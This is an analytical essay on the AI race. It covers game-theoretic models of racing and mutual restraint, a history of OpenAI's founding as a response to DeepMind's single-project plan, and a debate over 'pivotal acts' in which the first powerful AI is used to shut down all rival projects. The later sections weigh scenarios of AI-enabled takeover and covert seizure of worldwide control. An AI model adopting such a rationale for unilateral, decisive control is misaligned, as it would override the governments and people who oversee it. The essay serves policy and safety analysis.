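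In the model, the companies race when the danger is low. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. For example, suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research advances half as fast. Keeping pace with that research lowers their growth by 10 percentage points, so both benefit from doing so if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 10 percent a year.

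Hidden progress makes such restraint harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The race in the model also never ends. A company that falls behind makes less profit but can always respond, whereas the loser of a race for a singleton might have no second chance.

### Whether one's own racing adds to the risk

The catastrophe cancels out completely from a second racer's decision whether to race only if joining adds no danger. The worse the catastrophe, the less added danger it takes to change that decision. When the catastrophe's severity, *C*, is 1,000, a second racer that raised the risk from 15 to 15.1 percent would have a reason to pause.

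A second racer could add danger by losing control of its own AI or, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, by leading the frontrunner to cut precautions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* leaves out both dangers by assuming that every race has the same risk and that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from causing harm. In a comment, its author acknowledges that pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival does if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

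Expecting a singleton can remove a reason for restraint. A state that expects the winner to shut down every other project can tell itself that its own failed attempt would do no harm. If it instead expected several powerful AIs to coexist, it would have to worry about its own AI even if it lost.

A competitor may instead believe that its participation makes the world safer. If its AI has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's has a 15 percent risk, joining the race with an even chance of winning lowers the total risk from 15 percent to 12.5 percent. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to race. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *D* times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. Suppose again that each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe and that deployment costs 10. A state that thought its own AGI was 90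 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent would deploy even if AGI had no economic value, because the premium of 20 exceeds the deployment cost.

Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his company's work as a safer alternative to someone else's, though they cannot all be the safest. Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up if each competitor blamed the other's standards. But an accident could reduce a developer's confidence in its own AI, which would reduce the saviour premium.

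### How bad it would be to lose

If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 in the illustration, a state will join a mutual pause with less fear of catastrophe. If losing is worth −1, the threshold for joining rises to 5.67. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, losing is less bad and a pause is easier to sustain.

How much this matters depends on what follows the pause. In the illustration, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody eventually wins and somebody loses, so a state that dreads losing is tempted to try to win early. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. A state that races alone then faces either victory or catastrophe, so how bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect whether it keeps the agreement. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad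 as winning is good, a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent makes mutual restraint stable. If the two are equally large, the risk has to be above 50 percent. An agreement that ends the race can therefore hold in cases where one that only postpones it would fail.

A reader of the post objected that victory may be worth more to the people making the decision than these figures imply. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might believe that a long delay would mean dying before the cure arrives. But if a rival is certain to race, the fear of losing matters under either kind of agreement, because it makes holding back alone less attractive.

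### What competitors seem to believe

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which should make a moratorium more attractive. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were giving these warnings. This is consistent with the cancellation effect, but also with the two governments not having taken the warnings seriously.

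In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk soon voiced support. Bueno de Mesquita explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may want common rules out of self-interest, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

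These statements suggest that the executives would prefer a slower race if everyone slowed down. Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference as well as those in a trust dilemma, so it doesn't show whether the executives would keep an agreement they could secretly break.

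## Whether DeepMind's plan for a single project provoked the founding of OpenAI

Several of the companies whose heads called for a slower race in September 2026 began because their founders did not trust an earlier company to build AGI. The first such break came in 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, whose head, Demis Hassabis, hoped that a single team would build safe AGI without rivals. OpenAI's founding is probably the best real test of whether a plan to end competition creates competitors, because the plan came first, Musk knew about it, and the founders discussed their reasons in emails that later became public.

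### One team of elite scientists

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on conversations with rivals such as Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Mallaby didn't interview Altman. He writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton" scenario offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on creating a safe superintelligence. The idea combined the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico with the space station of Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero Hassabis identified with.

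Mallaby uses "singleton" somewhat differently from Bostrom. *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence*, Hidden Forces' notes to a podcast interview with Mallaby, describes it as one safety-minded laboratory developing AGI for all humanity, whereas Bostrom's singleton is a world order. A laboratory could have no rivals and still obey a government. But if the first superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, a project without close rivals would be well placed to form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and outsiders would have to trust it not to.

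Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates the case for a single project. In the model, teams skimp on safety only because a rival might overtake them, so a team with no rivals could take all the time it needed. But the plan works only if everyone else who could build AGI joins the project or stays out of the field, and Hassabis had no power to make them do either.

By 2015 the project also belonged to Google. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to the company in early 2014 for £400 million, mainly to get enough computing power, and Google had promised a board to oversee AI safety.

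### The meeting at SpaceX

In 2015 DeepMind arranged a secret gathering of philosophers and technologists to put Google's promise into practice. According to an account quoted by a commenter in *williamkiely's shortform*, a forum thread about Mallaby's book, Hassabis let Musk host the meeting at his headquarters in Hawthorne, California, partly to "lock in potential rivals" and partly to promote the idea of a single project. In the same account, Musk listened to presentations by DeepMind's founders and then joined Altman in starting a competitor.

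LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was another guest, and Fortune (2015) named both men among those who started OpenAI that December. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two had come to hear DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him," in a passage quoted in Peter McCluskey's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*.

Altman proposed a rival project to Musk in May, and by late June they had agreed on its outline. If the safety board met after that, the presentations may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but they did not give him the idea.

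Hoffman's role doesn't fit a simple story of betrayal either. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help DeepMind break away from Google. Since he was willing to fund an independent DeepMind, he presumably did not see Hassabis's project as a threat in itself.

### What the founders wrote to each other

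*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", which is also how Hassabis liked to describe his own plan.

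A month later Altman proposed that the new group create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology, and five people (Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires) would decide how to use it when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The founders wanted to distribute the benefits of AGI widely, but they also meant to build it first.

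Altman named Google in his first email but did not mention DeepMind's hope for a single project. Musk was more specific in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Musk's fear of DeepMind winning also affected what OpenAI spent. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had asked whether to offer recruits more money, and Musk told him in the same message to go higher and do whatever it took, or DeepMind would beat them.

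DeepMind was bidding for the same people as OpenAI. In December 2015, Altman heard that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's first recruits. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked its members to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. As in the contest model, much of this spending only offset a rival's spending.

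These messages are better evidence of motive than a mission statement, since their writers were not addressing the public or a court. But they are not neutral, because opposing sides in a lawsuit chose many of the emails that became public, and Altman, who wanted Musk's money, had reason to appeal to a fear he knew Musk had.

OpenAI publicly proposed to counter the danger of a single ruler by spreading the technology. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The following month, Musk said OpenAI existed to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person."

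The founders had already agreed on an exception to openness. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk an essay arguing that open AI research could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build a dangerous system. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and that openness would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup". If OpenAI had reached AGI first on those terms, it would have held the position that Musk feared DeepMind would hold, and the public would have had to trust its promise to share.

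### Fear of Musk inside OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI needed far more computing power. In July Sutskever urged his colleagues to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip startup, would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone else. The founders decided they needed investors, and therefore a for-profit company, and then had to settle who would control it.

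In a post written during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. His email of 13 September 2017 is milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and he would have about a quarter of the influence once the board had grown to 16 people. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between him and the others, reported that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI.

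A week later the two men wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. But they told Musk that the proposed structure would let him "become a dictator if [he] chose to", and that he had shown in the negotiations how much control mattered to him. Musk had argued that they could always leave. They answered that this threat would carry little weight once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual.

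They did not fully trust Altman either. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes an email in which they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from raising the question of control sooner. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after they sent the email, and he left the board in February 2018.

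The email is good evidence that the fear of a single ruler is not specific to DeepMind. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, and he had helped start OpenAI so that no one person would. His partners still thought he might keep control. Anyone else who led a project to build the first AGI could expect similar doubts, because good intentions are hard to prove and a leader can abandon them later.

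However, Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms in 2017 and did not start another laboratory. OpenAI remained a non-profit until it added a capped-profit company in 2019. People who fear a singleton can therefore demand checks inside a project instead of founding a rival, at least while the project still needs something from them.

OpenAI's leaders also understood the danger of the race they had joined. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI should make clear that it would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. In the same email he proposed expanding the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

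### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that OpenAI's story was part of a pattern among early AI laboratories, which he called "a competitive safety thing". DeepMind's two scientific founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, had met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then set out to be safer than DeepMind, and the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic thought OpenAI was not safe enough.

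He includes xAI, which Musk started in 2023, because Musk had spoken of his terror of AI since about 2012. But the company's announced purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, and Musk had other reasons to want his own laboratory, having failed to buy DeepMind and to get control of OpenAI.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, some months after helping in a brief attempt to remove Altman. Futurism speculates that worries like those in the 2017 email may have inspired the attempt. When he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence that June, they gave a different reason for founding it, which was to work only on a safe superintelligence without interference from short-term commercial pressure. A small team of elite researchers with that one purpose is close to what Hassabis had imagined, but it now had to compete with several others.

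Of these four companies, only OpenAI clearly grew out of a fear that a particular competitor would rule the world. Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was not careful enough, and Safe Superintelligence's objected to the pressure to sell products. The later splits therefore support a broader claim than the one about singletons, which is that people who think AGI will be decisive are reluctant to leave it to anyone they consider less careful than themselves. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". Founders also have a commercial reason to say they are more careful, since it helps them recruit scientists who worry about the technology.

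### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by adding a profit-making company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the three-week trial "laid bare the fears and ambitions" that had brought the founders together and then driven them apart.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that he had missed a three-year deadline and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

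So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose, let alone why its founders started it. But the lawsuit produced documents and testimony that bear on their reasons. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes an email, written around the end of 2018, in which Musk complained that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google". He was still judging the company by whether it could balance DeepMind, three years after its founding and several months after he had left the board. In pretrial testimony, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

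Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI may itself have been part of the race. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers described the suit as a tactic to slow down a competitor of xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk denied this.

### Other reasons to start a rival

Musk's failed attempt to buy DeepMind in early 2014 is one alternative explanation for OpenAI's founding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby traces the attempt to a conversation in which Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build a rocket and follow Musk there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too. Hassabis later turned down his offer because Musk had no serious computing power.

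Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later. Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on. Resentment would explain the personal tone of Musk's emails. The bid also casts doubt on his stated objection to "one mind". If it had succeeded, Musk would have owned the leading AGI project himself. In 2017 he also asked for initial control of OpenAI. His conduct suggests he objected less to one person having so much power than to that person being Hassabis or someone at Google.

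Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, supports the same conclusion. Page thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk reacted strongly. If the owner of the leading laboratory does not mind whether humanity survives, that is a good reason to want a competitor, whatever the laboratory plans to do.

Distrust of Google explains Altman's part in founding OpenAI better than DeepMind's plan does. His argument in May 2015 needed only two premises, that somebody would build AGI and that Google should not be first. It would have been just as strong if Hassabis had never hoped for a single project. According to Mallaby, Altman pitched OpenAI as a more virtuous alternative to a profit-making giant, which also helped with hiring. As DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's recruits were saying DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the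 right thing" on its side.

The pay figures in the emails suggest that money was not the main motive for the scientists who joined. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new recruits $175,000 a year and a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook, mostly in shares, and another had a verbal offer there of about $1.25 million. Money mattered more in the turn towards profit in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let it influence them. According to OpenAI, Musk also said that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

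Another explanation, from a commenter in williamkiely's thread, is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico led directly to OpenAI by persuading Musk that AI would be enormously important. This fits the contest model, in which competitors try harder when they believe more is at stake. On this account, belief in a decisive prize could have produced a rival even without DeepMind's plan, though the plan gave Musk a specific opponent to fear.

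The evidence suggests that DeepMind's plan contributed to Musk's decision and to OpenAI's promise to distribute power, but that both would probably have happened without it. Google's dominance alone gave the founders enough reason to compete. Hoffman's pledge and Musk's bid both suggest that opponents of the leading project cared more about who owned it than about whether it was the only one.

### Whether a race would have come anyway

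DeepMind always had competitors. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a separate laboratory inside Google, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Facebook had offered more than Google to buy DeepMind. These companies had reason to invest in AI whether or not they feared a singleton, because it could improve products they already sold.

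For reasons like these, *williamkiely's shortform* argues that several firms would have ended up competing for AGI even without OpenAI's founders, perhaps on a different timetable. Mallaby also leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. According to one passage in his book, rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies.

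McCluskey doubts the claim about China. He points out that countries have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today. He also thinks Mallaby's history shows that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and he suspects that people mention China to justify a competition they want for less noble reasons. But he is unsure whether Mallaby endorses the claim or is only reporting what Hassabis thinks.

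The emails mostly support McCluskey about China. Altman did not mention it in his early proposals. Musk brought it up in July 2017, when OpenAI was already a year and a half old, by sending his colleagues an article about Beijing's plans for AI and suggesting that it might be "another reason to change course". This shows only that China did not cause the first split. McCluskey's comparison with nuclear treaties is weaker, because governments negotiated those treaties and could enforce them at home, while in 2015 no government was trying to limit the number of AGI projects. Hassabis could only try to persuade wealthy people to stay out of a field that he had told them would change the world.

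The founding of OpenAI did not immediately turn AI research into a frantic race. Mallaby says DeepMind fought to stop Sutskever from joining OpenAI but was otherwise not very worried, because it was far ahead. It remained fairly relaxed until the release of ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind's plan therefore helped to provoke a rival, but one that took seven years to put DeepMind under real pressure. The two projects could perhaps have joined forces during those years. bdnews24 (2025) reports, citing four people familiar with the episode, that OpenAI offered DeepMind a joint venture on advanced AI around 2019 and that Hassabis declined.

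Hassabis has since given up the idea that one lab can make AGI safe for everyone. According to the notes for an interview with Mallaby on Unsupervised Learning, a technology podcast, he now regards safety as a collective action problem that only governments can solve.

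## Plans to use the first powerful AI to stop all other projects

Some writers on AI safety have considered a more forceful plan than Hassabis's, in which the first group to build a powerful and controllable AI uses it to stop every other project. They call this a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, defines the term more broadly as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, so greatly enhancing human intelligence might also qualify. But stopping all other projects is the kind relevant to a race, because whoever did it would become something close to a singleton, at least for a while.

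### Why one project might have to stop the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). It runs roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone if its builders fail to align it, meaning to give it goals that are safe for people. Nobody gets a second try.
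2. The necessary chips and knowledge keep spreading. Two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
3. If the strongest competitors all hold back, weaker ones eventually catch up. Restraint therefore only delays the disaster, unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere.
4. Building a weak, harmless AI does not help, because a careless rival can still destroy the world a few months later.
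5. So while only one group or a few have AGI, somebody must use it to prevent the others from building an unsafe one.

Yudkowsky's usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power the task would take.

These plans appeal because the world would run the risk of building an AGI only once. If ten projects each build one with an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 65 percent, and with twenty projects it is 88 percent. If the first project succeeds and then stops the others, the total stays at 10 percent. This assumes that hurrying does not make the first project more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues' model gives reason to doubt.

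Nate Soares, also of MIRI, adds a moral argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks the duty to prevent a catastrophe falls on whoever is able to. He says that group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. It should not impose its own values, for the same reason that we should be glad the Romans could not make their morals permanent.

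The plan requires an AI that its builders can trust with an enormous task. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted an insider as saying, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A developer that attempted a pivotal act without such a plan might cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

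The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already heard the argument from dozens of people when he replied to it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022). Critch argues that much of the harm comes from the years an organisation spends preparing to shut down all its competitors by force, and that this harm occurs even if the organisation never gets the chance to do so.

The project's problems start with hiring, because it needs people who are willing to take, or at least tolerate, a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which then become less willing to cooperate. As the staff grows, its members know each other less well, and anyone who questions the plan may look like a potential defector. Critch adds in his follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that a chief executive would have reason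 to fear these employees too, since people who would override everyone else's rights for the greater good might do the same to their employer.

Other laboratories eventually find out about the plan, partly because staff change jobs. They learn that a competitor is willing to invade their property, and Critch thinks they may even fear for their physical safety. Each then has more reason to finish first, to keep some control over the future and to apply its own ideas about safety. If the project gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, even though that is when they most need time to check that it is safe.

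Governments would be alarmed as well. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that the power needed to restrict everyone's computers would also let a company dictate a new world order. Governments would therefore be right to see the company as a threat to their existence, however modest it said its aims were.

Critch presents these effects as predictions rather than findings. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, so there was no obvious case to study. The closest example is the founding of OpenAI, to which fear of DeepMind's plan contributed. DeepMind had only hoped to work without rivals, and a plan to shut rivals down would presumably cause more alarm.

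### The missing step in the argument

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction if its builders do not align it very carefully. He also accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after somebody builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

The inference leaves out what people outside the company could do. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring about regulation. The premises show at most that somebody must stop dangerous projects, and Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware in an emergency. But he does not want AGI developers to plan to do this themselves. He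 would prefer several states and companies each to carry out a separate part of the change.

Christiano questions whether any single act has to be decisive. Well-aligned AI systems could do safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up resources and opportunities that an unsafe AI would need to grow explosively. Each step might reduce the danger only a little, but together they could reduce it a lot. This approach works best if AI improves gradually, because a sudden leap would leave little time for many small steps.

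Events in 2026 partly support Critch's prediction about demonstrations. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. Alarm at the model's abilities moved a government that had shown little interest in restraint, but it did not lead governments to stop dangerous projects everywhere, which is what the pivotal act is supposed to achieve.

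### How a credible plan can change the game

Yefreitor, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, made part of Critch's worry precise in a short post, *Claim*. In it, two equally capable projects each decide whether to race. If one builds a safe AI and can immediately control all other AI development, the world runs the risk of catastrophe only once. Without a plan to take such control, two racing projects both build their AIs, and the world runs the risk twice.

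Suppose each project values a catastrophe at −100, its own success at 20, and a rival's success or a world without AGI at 0. Each AI has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the average payoff to the project that makes the choice in the left-hand column.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −20 |
| **Race, if the winner will stop all others** | −4 | −12 |
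| **Race, if both AIs will be built** | −4 | −29.6 |

The −12 is an 80 percent chance of safety times an average prize of 10 (each project has even odds of winning), minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe. If both projects build their AIs, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe falls to 64 percent, and the same calculation gives −29.6.

Without the plan, each project does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The plan makes racing the better response to a rival that races, with a payoff of −12 compared with −20 for holding back, because a second racer no longer adds any danger. This turns a game in which both projects would hold back into a trust dilemma.

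Yefreitor had software do the algebra and did not check it carefully, but most of it holds. Here *p* is the risk from each AI, and *A* and *B* are the values of one's own success and the rival's, as fractions of the harm of a catastrophe.

- With the plan, mutual racing is always stable, however slightly a project prefers its own success to its rival's.
- Without the plan, mutual racing is stable only if *p* is below (*A* − *B*)/(2 + *A* + *B*), which is 9 percent in the example.
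- Mutual restraint is stable in either case if *p* is above *A*/(1 + *A*), or 17 percent in the example. When the risk is between 9 and 17 percent and there is no plan, one project races and the other holds back, an outcome the post does not mention.

A credible plan to stop all other projects makes mutual restraint more fragile, but not impossible. Restraint survives a small chance that the other side will race by mistake whenever restraint is strictly the best reply to restraint. (Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives such mistakes "trembling-hand perfect".) In the example, a project should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Yefreitor is therefore wrong that restraint never survives such mistakes when the winner will stop all others.

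The plan might also make losing worse. If living under the rival's control is worth −20 instead of 0, each project needs to be more than 80 percent confident that the other will hold back.

Defenders of the plan have a good reply based on the same numbers. If both projects are going to race anyway, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 36 to 20 percent. Even if announcing the plan made a race certain, it would reduce the total risk if the chance of a race was already above 56 percent. However, these figures leave out the effect of hurry. If racing raised the risk from the winner's AI above 36 percent, the plan would be worse than letting two careful projects both build their AIs. And if the winner's risk rose above about 27 percent, a project would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, though it might not realise this if it trusted its own safety work too much.

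### If governments cannot agree in time

Critch's alternative fails if the outsiders do nothing. His critics pointed out in 2022 that the world had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though people understand plagues much better than AI and there is less money in making them. Soares expects committees to run an AGI project about as badly as they run other things. He thinks modest coordination may succeed but a single global project is out of reach.

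Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, replied under Soares's essay that governments can act faster than this suggests. His examples were the treaty against biological weapons, which Britain proposed in August 1968 and states signed in 1972, and the New START nuclear treaty, which took about two years. But Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, thought there might be only one to five years between the first AI that could match top scientists and the point when people can no longer keep up with such systems. Negotiations as long as those in Belfield's examples would fit into the longer end of that range only if they began at once. In both cases, governments also already understood the weapons.

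By mid-2026 many people inside the industry wanted an agreement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to Washington. The signatories acknowledged that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Yudkowsky makes the same point as part of his case, but the signatories concluded that government should step in.

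A pivotal act also has to work, so pessimism about agreements is not enough to favour one. Christiano thinks ordinary political influence would need unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance of working than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Neither side has good evidence for its probabilities.

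### If the developer keeps the plan secret

A developer would struggle to avoid alarming its rivals by keeping the plan secret, because a plan on this scale needs many people, and some of them will leave or talk. If 100 employees know about it and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 5 percent. The 2026 petition also shows that many employees of AI companies will take a public position on what the industry should do.

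Foreign intelligence services may learn of such a plan without a leak. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies had told him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. They saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. A company that cannot protect its models from China is unlikely to be able to hide what it plans to do with them.

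Secrecy also does not reassure rivals who can guess what a project is doing. If they know that a company is close to a powerful AI but cannot see its intentions, they may assume the worst. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that competitors have reason to act early because nobody can easily tell when an AI has become decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as grounds for espionage and even military intervention, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive.

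In another version of the plan, developers would not prepare for a pivotal act, so they would have nothing to hide, but well-meaning ones would agree in principle that whoever becomes able to perform one should do so. This would avoid years of building a hostile organisation. In theory, it would also stop careful developers from racing each other, since each would be content for another careful developer to win, but they rarely agree on who is careful, as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

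Such a norm would also be subject to what Bostrom and his co-authors called the "unilateralist's curse", which Tan sees in the race to AGI. When several parties can each take the same drastic step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's benefits is likely to take it. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough, the chance that at least one acts on the mistake is 41 percent.

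### If nothing weaker would work

Many of these problems would disappear if a developer could stop dangerous projects with a weak, safe AI, but according to Yudkowsky, "there are no pivotal weak acts." Preventing anyone on Earth from building AGI takes a lot of power, because other people do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those trying to stop them. If a modest tool were enough, somebody could do it today. An AI that could do it would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

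Critch quotes this passage and agrees with it, but he draws the opposite lesson, that if any single step of this size is unsafe, nobody should try to get the whole change from one organisation. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Critch's own example, a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI, sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused. Yudkowsky's demand for detail is fair, and it applies to anyone who proposes to stop all dangerous AI. A treaty might have more consent behind it than a company's plan, but it would still need enforcement.

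Arbital describes an act that would not directly coerce anyone. A limited AI would make it possible to run copies of fifty human researchers on computers at 10,000 times normal speed. In six months, each copy would have 5,000 years to work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but they would have far more working time than their competitors. However, an AI that could help copy human minds would have to be very powerful, and rivals who learned of the project might fear it as much as any other attempt to gain a decisive lead.

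### How much time the act would buy

Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act to prevent others from destroying the world "in six months or three years". Destroying their equipment once would not be enough, because its owners would still know how to build AGI and could rebuild more secretly, with a new reason to hurry.

The benefit could fade within a few years. As a rough calculation, suppose the act leaves rivals with a hundredth of the computing power they need to build a dangerous AI. If they double their computing power every year while better methods halve the amount they need, the gap shrinks by a factor of four a year and closes in about 3.3 years. Leaving them with only a thousandth adds about 20 months. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to solve alignment or to reach an agreement, which the attack would have made harder.

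The longer the act has to last, the more people it must restrain. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Bensinger predicted that people would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on a mass-market personal computer. Preventing that would take permanent control over how people everywhere use computers.

Governments would also have the motive and the means to retaliate. They could arrest the team, seize its AI and use it for other purposes, perhaps to continue the race. Even if one government supported the team, the others would have lost valuable property and would fear that government. To keep other projects from restarting, the team would have to withstand every major state, or win enough of them over, for as long as the danger lasted. *The rival AI deployment problem*, also by Belfield, covers this situation from the rival's side and suggests that an agreement before anyone deploys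 such an AI may be the least bad response.

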